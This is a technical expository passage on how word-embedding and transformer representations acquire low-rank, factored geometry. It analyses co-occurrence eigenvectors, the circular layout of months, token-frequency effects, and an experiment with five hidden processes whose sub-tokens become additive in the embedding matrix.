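After the small start, the random directions are negligible as soon as the first mode has grown, so the participation ratio drops to about 1 almost immediately. It then climbs as further modes grow. Karkada and colleagues describe this climb as a rise in effective rank, one learned direction at a time. The initial value of 100 does not fit that description because the participation ratio ignores overall scale and counts 100 equally small noise directions as 100 directions.

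With large starting values, the same five modes emerge from a random bulk that still makes up much of the table. The participation ratio falls throughout because a few directions outgrow the rest. Both runs use the same data and approach the same final value, 2.82, so whether the effective rank rises or falls depends partly on the scale of the starting values. It can fall even while the model keeps adding features. For simplicity, the run with large starting values assumes that the directions are aligned from the beginning, but in a real table they would also have to rotate.

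### Months on a circle, years on a curve

Finding the eigenvectors of M generally takes a computer, but some groups of words have statistics regular enough that the eigenvectors can be worked out by hand. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March therefore have nearly the same entry in M as June and August. The paper calls this translation symmetry.

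Number the months from 0 to 11 and let C(r) be the entry of M for two months r steps apart. Multiplying the twelve-by-twelve table by a cosine wave that completes n cycles a year returns the same wave, rescaled:

$$\sum_{j} C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi n j}{12} = \lambda_n \cos\frac{2\pi n i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_n = \sum_{r} C(r)\cos\frac{2\pi n r}{12} .$$

This works because C is the same forwards and backwards in time, so the sine terms cancel when the cosine is expanded. The sine wave with n cycles is an eigenvector too, with the same eigenvalue. After centring, which removes the constant wave, the vector of month i in its principal components is

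$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \dots\right).$$

The last wave, with six cycles, only alternates between +1 and −1, so it has no sine partner and its factor is √(1/12).

The eigenvalues depend on how quickly C falls off. Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential decline fits Wikipedia well, except for the entries that pair a month with itself. If the excess falls by a factor ρ with each month of separation, counting both ways round the year and any further laps, then

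$$\lambda_n = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1 - 2\rho\cos(2\pi n/12) + \rho^2} .$$

The value ρ = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, gives the following spectrum.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

In the first two components, the months lie on a circle of radius 0.57, in calendar order and 30 degrees apart, with January opposite July. In the next two, they go around a circle twice a year, so January and July coincide. Adding one of these twice-yearly components as a third dimension bends the first circle into a saddle shape. Since paired components have equal eigenvalues, the data determine the circle but not its axes, so an axis from winter to summer is no more correct than one from spring to autumn.

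Years do not wrap around, so the ends of the scale change the waves. Place the years evenly from x = −1 to x = 1 and suppose that the excess falls off as $\exp(-|\Delta x|/\sigma)$. When there are many years, the n-th component is proportional to

$$\sin(k_n x)\ \text{for odd } n, \qquad \cos(k_n x) - \frac{\sin k_n}{k_n}\ \text{for even } n,$$

and its variance is proportional to $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k_n^2)$. The wavenumbers $k_n$ solve $\tan k = -\sigma k$ for odd n and $\tan k = k/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$ for even n. With σ = 1, the first four are 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 and 6.36, and these components hold 45%, 20%, 9% and 6% of the variance. The first one runs along the timeline and turns back slightly near the ends. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting one against the other gives an arch, and the later components add ripples to it.

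Karkada and colleagues tested the formulas on vectors computed from the co-occurrence matrix of 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated σ from the word counts, not from the vectors. The months formed a circle and the years 1700 to 2020 formed the rippled curve. When the researchers treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the dates also followed the predicted waves. The formulas usually gave the wrong absolute sizes for the components but the right relative sizes and wavelengths. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they computed the components. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily. The waves are weaker evidence than the order and the wavelengths, because principal component analysis can produce waves from almost any smooth data.

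They also tested Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Its hidden states for the months formed a circle, and those for the years formed a similar curve. Hidden states are vectors from inside the network, not rows of the embedding matrix. This difference is crucial for years because Gemma splits numbers into digits, so no year has its own row. Years that end in the same digits also had similar hidden states, which the theory does not predict. The case is stronger for months. When the prompt was only the name of the month, "May" was out of place at every layer, as it was in the word vectors, and adding the rest of the sentence moved it towards the circle.

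### What survives when the co-occurrences are removed

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by replacing the probability of each pair of months with the value expected by chance. This sets every month-to-month entry of M to zero and leaves the months' co-occurrences with all other words intact. The abstract of the 2026 paper instead describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur.

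With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in calendar order, and their dot products nearly matched the deleted entries. The other words supply the missing information, because "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A matrix with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but one with the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

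The recovery depends on the table having too few dimensions to represent every detail of M. A table with enough dimensions could reproduce the zeros. A smaller one keeps only the large eigenvalues, and the eigenvalue of a seasonal wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting 144 entries changes M by a fixed amount, so it hardly affects a wave that hundreds of words share. This is good evidence that the geometry of the months belongs to a larger group of words. The other seasonal words also help the pattern pass the detection threshold for outliers, since twelve months alone would need a very large shared shift to stand out in the spectrum of the full vocabulary.

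Features with two values behave similarly. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the structure behind analogies already appears in the top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix, and persists when every word pair that illustrates a given relation is removed from the corpus. They explain this with a model in which each word is a list of binary attributes, such as male or female and royal or not.

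In the version of this model that Karkada and colleagues use, agreement between two words on attribute r multiplies their co-occurrence by $1+c_r$, and disagreement multiplies it by $1-c_r$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{PMI} = \text{constant} + \sum_r \beta_r\,a_r b_r, \qquad \beta_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+c_r}{1-c_r},$$

where $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the two words' values, +1 or −1. If the vocabulary has exactly one word for every combination of m attributes, the list of all the words' values of attribute r is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $2^m\beta_r$. With two attributes of strength 0.5 and 0.2, the eigenvalues are 2.20 and 0.81, so the embedding matrix has singular values of 1.48 and 0.90, each for one attribute alone. Karkada and colleagues add a season to every word and find that the seasonal waves occupy directions perpendicular to all the attributes.

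The derivation of a partitioned representation space from text statistics assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which isn't true of English. Missing words make attributes correlated, and the components then mix them, as they did when "rocks" was removed from the six-token table. Karkada and colleagues (2025) found this kind of mixture in real word vectors, where the differences between paired words, such as "went" minus "going", were spread over a handful of leading components instead of lying along one.

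### From pairs of words to the next token

Several steps of the theory fail for a transformer. A transformer predicts each token from everything before it, while M contains only pairs. Karkada and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the corresponding target for sequences of L tokens is an array with L dimensions, and a single list of eigenvectors is not enough to solve for it. The weighting also differs, because next-token training counts every position in the text once and so gives common tokens far more influence than rare ones. The best low-rank table has no known formula for arbitrary weights.

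Separate input and output tables cause another difficulty. If a model's predictions depend on the product $EE'^\top$ of two tables, then doubling a column of one and halving the same column of the other leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the singular values of both tables. More generally, any invertible linear map applied to one table can be undone in the other. The data therefore determine the product, but each table's singular values also depend on the starting values and the training method. Karkada and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by assuming matched starting values for the two tables. A transformer without weight tying has many layers between its tables, and these could compensate for much of this rescaling.

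Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse next-token training using a table with one row for each token and one column for each distinct context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract the mean of each column. They claim that, after long training, the scores a model gives to all tokens in all contexts become roughly proportional to this centred table. If the centred table has singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the unembedding matrix is then proportional to $U\sqrt{\Sigma}$, up to a rotation.

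The table ignores how often a token follows a context because a model can always reduce its loss a little by lowering the scores of tokens that never follow. Those scores keep falling for as long as training continues, while the differences between the scores of tokens that do follow settle at finite values. The distinction between zeros and ones in the table therefore eventually outweighs differences in frequency.

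For example, suppose the table has four tokens. "Dog" and "trout" can follow "The organism that moves is", and "apple" and "tulip" can follow "The organism that uses sunlight is". Each token also follows one context of its own, such as "The organism that barks is" for "dog". The centred table has singular values 1.73, 1 and 1. The first left singular vector separates the animals from the plants. The other two have equal singular values, so they can separate "dog" from "trout" and "apple" from "tulip", or be any mixture of these two distinctions.

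Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, for a squared loss, the modes grow by the same equation as in word2vec, with the singular values of the centred table in place of λ. Starting from 0.001, the difference between animals and plants would reach half its final size at a time of about 2.15, and the finer differences at 3.45. They observed this order in a small transformer trained with the usual loss on sentences of this type. It learned the broad categories by the 20th pass through the data and the narrower ones between the 40th and the 200th.

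The results were less clear for natural text. The experiments used 1,000 tokens and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, which contains simple children's stories, and the same numbers from WikiText-2, which contains Wikipedia articles. Individual singular vectors mostly had no clear meaning. Sorting tokens by the signs of their entries in the first five to seven vectors at once produced recognisable groups. In TinyStories, positive entries in the first two vectors picked out verbs, the third vector separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated forms in "-ing". This supports the view that a linguistic feature corresponds to a combination of singular directions. The evidence is moderate, because according to the paper only some of the groups are coherent, and with 32 possible groups from five signs or 128 from seven, a few would probably look meaningful by chance.

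The theory makes the strong assumptions that the vector for each context can take any value and that the model has at least as many dimensions as the rank of the centred table. The authors guarantee the second condition by assuming that the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size V, but language models typically have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a narrower model to keep the d largest singular directions, but they tested this with a squared loss and synthetic data.

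### Token frequency as a rival explanation

The same theory allows a smooth power-law spectrum that does not reflect shared features such as grammar or meaning. Long contexts rarely repeat, and if every context occurred only once, each column of Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table would contain a single 1, so no two tokens would share a context. Before centring, the singular values would be the square roots of the token counts, and each left singular vector would correspond to one token. If the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the singular values of the unembedding matrix would then fall off roughly as $k^{-1/4}$.

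Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider a related case where half the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. The largest singular values, √R, belong to distinctions among the common classes, and the smallest, 1, to distinctions among the rare ones. The model therefore learns to distinguish the common classes first. When the researchers reweighted the examples to offset the imbalance, all the singular values became equal and the model learned all the distinctions at once. So a large singular value may reflect only that some tokens are common. For real text, they argue that short contexts do repeat, and that tokens sharing them have similar rows.

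*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* makes a much stronger claim about frequency. According to its abstract, the paper proves that a power-law decay in the singular values of embeddings is a fundamental requisite for encoding meaning. The proof starts from the covariance matrix of running text,

$$\Sigma = \sum_k p_k\,v_k v_k^\top ,$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of the k-th most common token and $v_k$ is its vector. Besides the frequency law described earlier, with $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, it assumes that every vector has length 1 and that any two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, they would be the eigenvectors of Σ, and the frequencies would be the eigenvalues. The power law in the conclusion is the one assumed for the frequencies. For a passage of n tokens, the k-th singular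 value then falls off as $k^{-\alpha/2}$ until it reaches a flat noise floor.

The other two assumptions, that the vectors have equal length and are all nearly perpendicular, rule out the conclusion about meaning. A random number generator produces such vectors, and in a table of them "dog" is no closer to "dogs" than to "parliament". The proof therefore holds even when the tokens share no features. It also does not apply to the embedding matrix itself, where such vectors give a nearly flat spectrum.

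Even for running text, the power law could cover only the start of the spectrum at realistic sizes, because 50,257 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. If frequencies are proportional to 1/k, the 100 most common tokens make up about 45% of the text. The remaining tokens share the other 668 directions, with an average eigenvalue of 0.0008, close to the frequency of the hundredth token. Beyond roughly the first hundred directions, the eigenvalues would reflect many rare tokens sharing the same directions instead of the frequencies of individual tokens.

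The paper also suggests how token frequency could shape learned weights. The gradient for a layer that reads the embeddings is the product of the embedded text and the error signal from the layer's output. Each of the gradient's singular values is therefore at most a constant multiple of the corresponding singular value of the embedded text, so they lie under the same declining curve, up to scale. This is only an upper limit, and the gradient's singular values could decline much faster, or its directions could have little to do with the most common tokens.

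## An experiment with known factors: how tokens come to be partitioned

Nobody has a complete list of the features in natural text, so a group of tokens that looks meaningful could be a coincidence. With artificial data, researchers can choose the features themselves. Shai and colleagues generated sequences from five hidden processes and trained small transformers to predict the next token. They found the five processes in the trained models' embedding matrix as well as in the deeper layers. Below, "factor" means one of these processes, and "sub-token" means the symbol a process contributes to a token.

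### Five processes behind one token

At every step, each factor emits one sub-token. Three factors have three possible sub-tokens and two have four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination is a separate token with its own number, for example

$$x = z_1 + 3z_2 + 9z_3 + 27z_4 + 108z_5 .$$

The sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 give token 308. Changing only the first from 2 to 1 gives token 307, and changing only the last from 2 to 3 gives token 416. The model receives only the token's number, which it uses to select a row of the embedding matrix. The rows start out random, so at first the embedding of token 308 is no more similar to those of 307 or 416 than to that of token 5. A start-of-sequence token brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens.

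The three factors with three sub-tokens are copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the sub-token that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or each of the other two with probability 0.2. One sub-token is therefore weak evidence about the next. After a 0, the chance of another 0 is 39%, compared with 33% without that information.

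The other two factors are copies of Bloch Walk. No finite set of hidden states can reproduce this process, but two numbers are enough to predict it. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a disc, and each sub-token moves the point. After a single 0, the chances that the next sub-token is 0, 1, 2 or 3 are 34%, 16%, 25% and 25%.

With these settings all 432 tokens are equally common, so differences in token frequency can't explain any structure in their rows. In natural text, frequency alone could produce a large singular value.

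The main model is a transformer in the style of GPT-2, with four layers and a width of 120. The researchers trained it with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients. They didn't use weight decay, which would have pulled all the weights towards zero. Each step used 25,000 sequences of eight tokens, so every token appeared more than 400 times per step. Training ran for 500,000 steps, covering 12.5 billion sequences. There are about 10²¹ possible eight-token sequences, far too many for the model to succeed by memorising them.

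### Ten dimensions or 242

The paper's main prediction is about activations, the vectors a model computes while it processes a sequence. The prediction builds on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers on hidden processes and found that the activations encode the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. These probabilities could be recovered with a linear map from the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer adds to.

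For one Mess3 factor, the ideal observer starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three hidden states. Seeing sub-token 0 changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and seeing a second 0 changes them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions.

With several factors, there are two ways to store such probabilities. Suppose there are only two factors, each with two hidden states, and the observer gives the first state of each a probability of p and q. A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations of states:

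$$pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q).$$

These four probabilities add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation stores only p and q, in two perpendicular directions. It loses no information as long as the two factors are independent given the tokens so far, because multiplication then recovers the four probabilities.

If the two hidden states are not independent, p and q are not enough to determine their joint probabilities. For example, if each state is 50-50, the joint probabilities are 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2 when the states are always equal, but 1/4 each when they are independent. The factored representation is p = q = 1/2 in both cases.

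A factored representation needs fewer dimensions than a joint one, and the difference grows quickly with the number of factors. Each of the five factors in the experiment is described by three probabilities that sum to one, so it varies in two dimensions. A joint representation of all five therefore varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues prove that the factored version is lossless whenever each factor's probabilities can be updated separately after every token. The factors may influence one another, as long as the observed tokens account for all of that influence.

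### Why the embeddings should need twelve

The embedding matrix requires a separate prediction, because it has one vector per token and contains no information about context. If the model encodes the sub-tokens separately, the vector of a token is a mean plus one contribution from each factor:

$$e_t = m + c_1(z_1) + c_2(z_2) + c_3(z_3) + c_4(z_4) + c_5(z_5).$$

Moving a constant from the contributions into m makes each factor's contributions add up to zero. The three contributions of a Mess3 factor then span at most two dimensions, since any two determine the third, and the four contributions of a Bloch Walk factor span at most three. After centring, the whole table has a rank of at most

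$$2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 .$$

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*. If k factors have $n_1, \dots, n_k$ values and the vectors are additive, the vectors span at most $1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$ dimensions. The 1 accounts for the mean, which centring removes. The paper studies CLIP, a model that gives images and captions vectors in the same space, using captions assembled from parts, such as a colour and an object.

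The prediction can also include the singular values, given one more assumption. Suppose that each factor has its own perpendicular subspace, in which its n sub-tokens are unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four). Over the 432 tokens, the squared lengths of one factor's contributions add up to 432. By symmetry, this total is divided equally among n − 1 directions, so each has the singular value

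$$s = \sqrt{\frac{432}{n-1}} .$$

| Factor | Number of copies | Dimensions in the embeddings | Singular values | Dimensions in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 2 each | 14.7 | 2 each |
| Bloch Walk | 2 | 3 each | 12.0 | 2 each |
| Total | 5 | 12 | six of 14.7, six of 12.0 | 10 |

The remaining 108 singular values would be zero. The start token could add a thirteenth direction, but it has only one row, so its singular value would be only about 2.2 if its centred vector were as long as the others (√5). The singular values of 14.7 and 12 depend on the assumption of unit lengths, which the training does not guarantee, but the count of 12 directions does not depend on it.

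Any assignment of numbers to the 432 tokens is the sum of a mean, the separate effects of the factors, and interactions, which depend on particular combinations of sub-tokens. Removing the mean leaves 431 dimensions, of which 12 belong to separate effects, 57 to interactions of two factors and 362 to interactions of three or more. A table without additive structure, whose interactions are arbitrary, could therefore fill all 120 available dimensions. In a random table, the separate effects account for 12/431 of the variance, or 2.8%.

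### Ten for the hidden process, twelve for the symbols

The two predictions differ because embeddings represent sub-tokens, while the activations near the output represent what the sub-tokens imply about the hidden processes. The counts agree for Mess3, which has three sub-tokens and three hidden states. Bloch Walk has four sub-tokens, but an observer can predict it by tracking only a point in a disc.

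The equations of Bloch Walk suggest a use for the extra dimension. From the centre of the disc, sub-tokens 0 and 1 move the point 0.6 up or down, and sub-tokens 2 and 3 move it 0.6 right or left. The corners of a square could encode these four movements, but the sub-tokens also act differently on a point that is already off-centre. If the point lies some distance to the right of the centre, a 0 or a 1 moves it to 80% of that distance on the left, whereas a 2 moves it further right. The next layer therefore needs to distinguish the pair 0 and 1 from the pair 2 and 3. No linear map can separate the pairs on a square, because they lie on diagonals with the same midpoint. Raising one diagonal above the other makes the pairs separable and turns the square into a tetrahedron.

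This distinction barely appears in the statistics of neighbouring tokens. The following table applies the word2vec theory's approach to this experiment. It lists the eigenvalues of the excess co-occurrence of adjacent tokens, which is the probability of each pair divided by the probability expected by chance, minus 1.

| What the eigenvectors distinguish | Number of eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
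| 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, in one Bloch Walk factor | 4 | 77.8 |
| Sub-tokens of one Mess3 factor | 6 | 38.0 |
| Combinations of two Bloch Walk sub-tokens | 4 | 14.0 |
| Combinations of a Bloch Walk and a Mess3 sub-token | 24 | 6.8 |
| Combinations of two Mess3 sub-tokens | 12 | 3.3 |
| The pair 0 and 1 from the pair 2 and 3, in one Bloch Walk factor | 2 | 0 |

Neighbouring pairs thus produce ten large directions, with a clear gap after the tenth. Replacing the excess with its logarithm, which better matches a softmax, removes the interactions and leaves only a weak, negative signal for the last distinction. So if a trained embedding matrix has twelve large directions instead of ten, the extra two probably reflect longer contexts, where a sub-token's effect depends on what came before it. A transformer with separate input and output tables need not follow the word2vec theory, so the eigenvalues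 are only a rough guide.

### The table before and after training

Shai and colleagues compared the embedding matrix at step 0 and at step 500,000. The trained matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, as the additive formula predicts. They then projected the tokens onto successive pairs of principal components, from the first and second to the eleventh and twelfth, and coloured each token by its sub-token for one factor at a time. The untrained matrix showed no pattern. In the trained matrix, different pairs of components separated the tokens by their sub-tokens for different factors, an arrangement they call "crystalline".

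Because the formula is additive, the plotted tokens should form a regular pattern, like a crystal. In a plane that belongs to a single Mess3 factor, each token's position depends only on that factor's sub-token, so the 432 tokens fall on three points, with 144 at each. If a plane contains one direction from each of two factors, the tokens form a small grid. A Bloch Walk factor needs three components, so some of the six pairs of components must combine factors or show only part of one.

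The researchers' most informative measurement was the fraction of variance in the token projections that each factor explains, calculated separately for each singular vector. A standard way to calculate this fraction is to group the tokens by their sub-token for that factor and divide the variance of the group means by the total variance. Because every combination of sub-tokens occurs exactly once, the five fractions for a singular vector cannot add up to more than 1, and any remainder is interaction or noise.

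For a random vector, the expected fraction is 2/431 for a Mess3 factor and 3/431 for a Bloch Walk factor, both below 1%. After training, the top 12 singular vectors had strong attributions and the rest had almost none. These attributions are much better evidence than the count of 12 alone, because shuffling the rows would destroy them but leave the count unchanged, as in the six-token example.

The attributions also bear on whether the factors' subspaces are perpendicular. The angles between principal components can't show this, because principal components are always perpendicular, whatever the model has learned. Suppose two factors each contribute one direction with the same singular value, and the directions are 80 degrees apart. The decomposition would return two perpendicular components, each attributed half to one factor and half to the other, as it would for any angle other than 90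 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, equal singular values mean the components could be any perpendicular pair in the plane of the two directions. Clean attribution to single factors therefore suggests that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and that their singular values differ, even though the three Mess3 factors have identical settings. Strong attribution that is divided between factors would still show that the table is additive, but not that each factor has its own subspace.

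### Growth or shrinkage

The paper describes the change in the spectrum as a lower effective rank. Its text does not specify whether the leading singular values grew, the others shrank, or both.

The singular values before training depend on the scale of the random initial weights. TransformerLens, the software library Shai and colleagues used, by default draws these weights with a standard deviation of 0.8 divided by the square root of the width, which is 0.073 for a width of 120 (*Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py*, 2026). If Shai and colleagues kept that default, the singular values of a random 433 by 120 matrix range from about 0.7 to 2.3.

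The results of training can be compared with two extreme cases. In the first, training adds the unit simplices described above and leaves the random part unchanged. In the second, training only removes the interactions, leaving just the additive part of the random table, which is 2.8% of the total.

| | Untrained table | Additive part grows, the rest stays | Additive part stays, the rest vanishes |
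|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 2.3 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| Entropy effective rank | 115 | 70 | 12 |
| Participation ratio | 94 | 14 | 11 |

Both cases lower the effective rank and would produce strong attributions for 12 singular vectors. In the second case, the singular values for those vectors would be smaller than the largest ones in the untrained table. The vertical scale of a singular value plot would therefore distinguish the two cases. Assuming the default initial scale, leading values above 2.3 must have grown during training.

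The description of the other singular values as negligible fits poorly if the leading values grew only to 14.7 and the random part did not shrink. The random part would still hold about 10% of the sum of squares, and its largest singular values, up to 2.3, would be visible next to 12 and 14.7. Either the random part also shrank, or the leading values grew well beyond those of unit simplices.

Without weight decay, only the training loss could shrink the random part. Shrinking it can reduce the loss because the transformer rescales its vectors to a standard size before each layer, and random components leave the useful ones smaller after rescaling. Growing the useful part has much the same effect, so the loss alone does not strongly favour either. Training was long enough for both. Adam typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate, here 0.0005, per step, so an entry of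 typical initial size could double or reach zero in about 150 steps.

Published code would make the matter easy to settle. The paper's repository, Astera's *Factored World Hypothesis*, lists configurations for training every main model. Its instructions give scripts for the figures on hidden-state probabilities, subspace overlap and noise, but not for the embedding figure. Anyone who retrains the main model can still calculate its embedding spectrum with a few lines of code.

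### Why a lookup table would become additive

The finding is not a mathematical necessity, at least for the input table. Trager and colleagues prove that in a model that scores pairs of items by dot products, the vectors are additive exactly when the model treats the factors as independent given the other item. The proof requires the other items' vectors to span the whole space. In next-token prediction, the corresponding vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. Given the context, the five sub-tokens of the next token are independent, so

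$$\ln p(x \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \ln p_n(z_n \mid \text{context}),$$

and a model with perfect predictions needs additive scores. The rows of its unembedding matrix must therefore be additive in every direction that the hidden states use. But by default TransformerLens gives a model of this type separate input and output tables, so the theorem does not apply directly to the embedding matrix.

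Limited space is another possible explanation. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that when a vocabulary is much larger than a model's width, the tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions in the unembedding matrix, so they must share feature directions. The proposition also needs its assumption that tokens share attributes, because many nearly perpendicular random vectors can fit in a small space without any shared features.

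At a width of 120, a shortage of dimensions could still contribute to the factoring. A linear map can read one factor's sub-tokens perfectly from an additive table, but from a random table of 432 rows it would explain only about 28% of their variance. Shai and colleagues also trained models with a width of 480, which exceeds both the 242 dimensions of a joint representation and the 433 tokens. At that width, a linear map can read any property of the tokens perfectly even from a random table. The activations of these models still became factored, so factoring in the activations does not require a shortage of dimensions. They report this test only for activations, and it would be worth repeating for the embedding matrix.

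Some models need additive vectors to handle new combinations of concepts. For example, a linear classifier trained on an image model's vectors for pictures of cats on top of people may have to recognise the person in a picture of a person on top of a cat. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that for such classifiers to work on all combinations after training on some, each vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and the difference between a concept's two values must be perpendicular to the differences for other concepts. The proof covers concepts with two values and assumes that every combination is recognisable and that training on any permitted subset gives the same probabilities. They found this structure only partially in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models,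 and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

That reasoning does not apply to an embedding matrix. An image model computes a vector for a new picture, whereas an embedding matrix only looks up a stored vector. If token 308 never occurred in training, its row would receive no gradient and would stay random, regardless of how the other 431 rows were arranged. In the experiment, every combination of sub-tokens has its own token, and every token occurs in every batch. The model must learn each row from that token's own occurrences and could in principle have stored every token separately.

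A more likely explanation is that all the rows feed into the same layers. If those layers read the first factor along one direction, training pushes the rows of all tokens with a 0 for that factor the same way along it, whatever their other sub-tokens are. The other factors push along their own directions, so the total change to each row is a sum of one contribution per factor. If this explanation is right, an additive pattern should grow on top of the random starting rows, but this hasn't yet been tested directly in this setting. For single hidden processes, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) had already predicted learned embedding vectors in detail by modifying the equations for optimal prediction to allow for the limits of the attention mechanism.

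### Factoring in the deeper layers

The activations support the same interpretation. In the untrained main model, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance of the activations after the last layer. Early in training this number fell below 10, and it then levelled off at 11, much as the growth equation for word2vec predicts. The joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions. The main model has only 120, so the runs with a width of 480 are essential to this comparison.

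To find the subspace of a single factor, Shai and colleagues varied its sub-tokens while holding those of the other four factors fixed. They subtracted the mean activation for each fixed setting and found the principal components of what remained. After training, the five factors measured separately needed a total of 14 dimensions, while the combined data needed 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had been exactly perpendicular. The excess seems to come from the Bloch Walk factors, which needed up to four dimensions each. However, the first two captured most of the variance and were enough to recover most of the expected geometry.

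They also measured the overlap between the subspaces of each pair of factors, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for fully overlapping. Training reduced the overlap substantially for all ten pairs, but only in the first two components of each factor. Low overlap alone would be weak evidence, because two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of only 0.017. It is more convincing here because the untrained model had a high overlap under the same procedure, and because the trained model uses so few dimensions in total.

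In another experiment, each factor after the first depended on the sub-token of the factor before it. The activations again needed 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, as the theory predicts, because the observed tokens account for the dependence. Natural features are rarely independent, so including this case makes the experiment more relevant to language.

### When factoring costs accuracy

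The researchers then replaced each token, with probability ε, with another token chosen at random, which made a factored representation insufficient. An observer cannot tell which tokens were replaced, and this uncertainty links the factors. The less likely a token looks for one factor, the more likely it is to have been replaced, and a replaced token carries almost no information about the other four factors either. The best prediction therefore depends on correlations between factors, which a factored representation cannot store.

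The activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of steps at every noise level, up to ε = 0.5, and later expanded again. With ε at 0.05 or below, the final result differed only slightly from the noiseless one. With ε at 0.1 or above, the variance spread over more and more dimensions as training continued and the loss kept falling, but its distribution still looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

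Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of the network to learn factored solutions even when they predict less well. The order of events is good evidence that factored solutions come first, but weaker evidence for an inductive bias, because the information about single factors is also the strongest signal in the data. In the noiseless pair statistics above, the ten eigenvalues for single factors are each either 78 or 38, and the largest for a combination is 14. A learner that picks up strong signals before weak ones would produce the same sequence. Separating the two explanations would require data in which some interactions are stronger than the effects of single factors.

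Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward, gave similar but less sharp results. In a simple recurrent network with a width of 32, 10 components captured about 95% of the variance. At a width of 64, it took about 16. In LSTMs, a more elaborate type, the variance was already spread more gradually across components at a width of 32. Factoring therefore also occurs outside transformers, but its sharpness depends on the architecture and width.

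### From 432 tokens to a natural vocabulary

The experiment shows that training only on next-token prediction can give groups of tokens separate directions according to features that are not visible in the tokens themselves. The evidence is strong for this kind of data because the ground truth is known, the untrained table provides a control, and token frequency cannot explain the pattern.

The evidence that the model uses the embedding structure is less direct. The appendix suggests that later layers use the factored subspaces because factoring starts at the embedding matrix. This is plausible, but the embedding analysis did not test it by changing the table. Trager and colleagues give a simple way to construct a suitable replacement, the table's closest additive approximation. In this approximation, each sub-token contributes the mean vector of all tokens that contain it, minus the overall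 mean. If this replacement left the predictions intact, the interactions and remaining noise would be irrelevant to the model.

Much of the result depends on a balance that natural vocabularies lack. Many combinations of features have no word, and some features are much more frequent than others. Removing some of the 432 combinations could mix the factors in the singular vectors, as removing "rocks" did in the six-token table. The rank would still be at most 12, because deleting rows cannot add dimensions.

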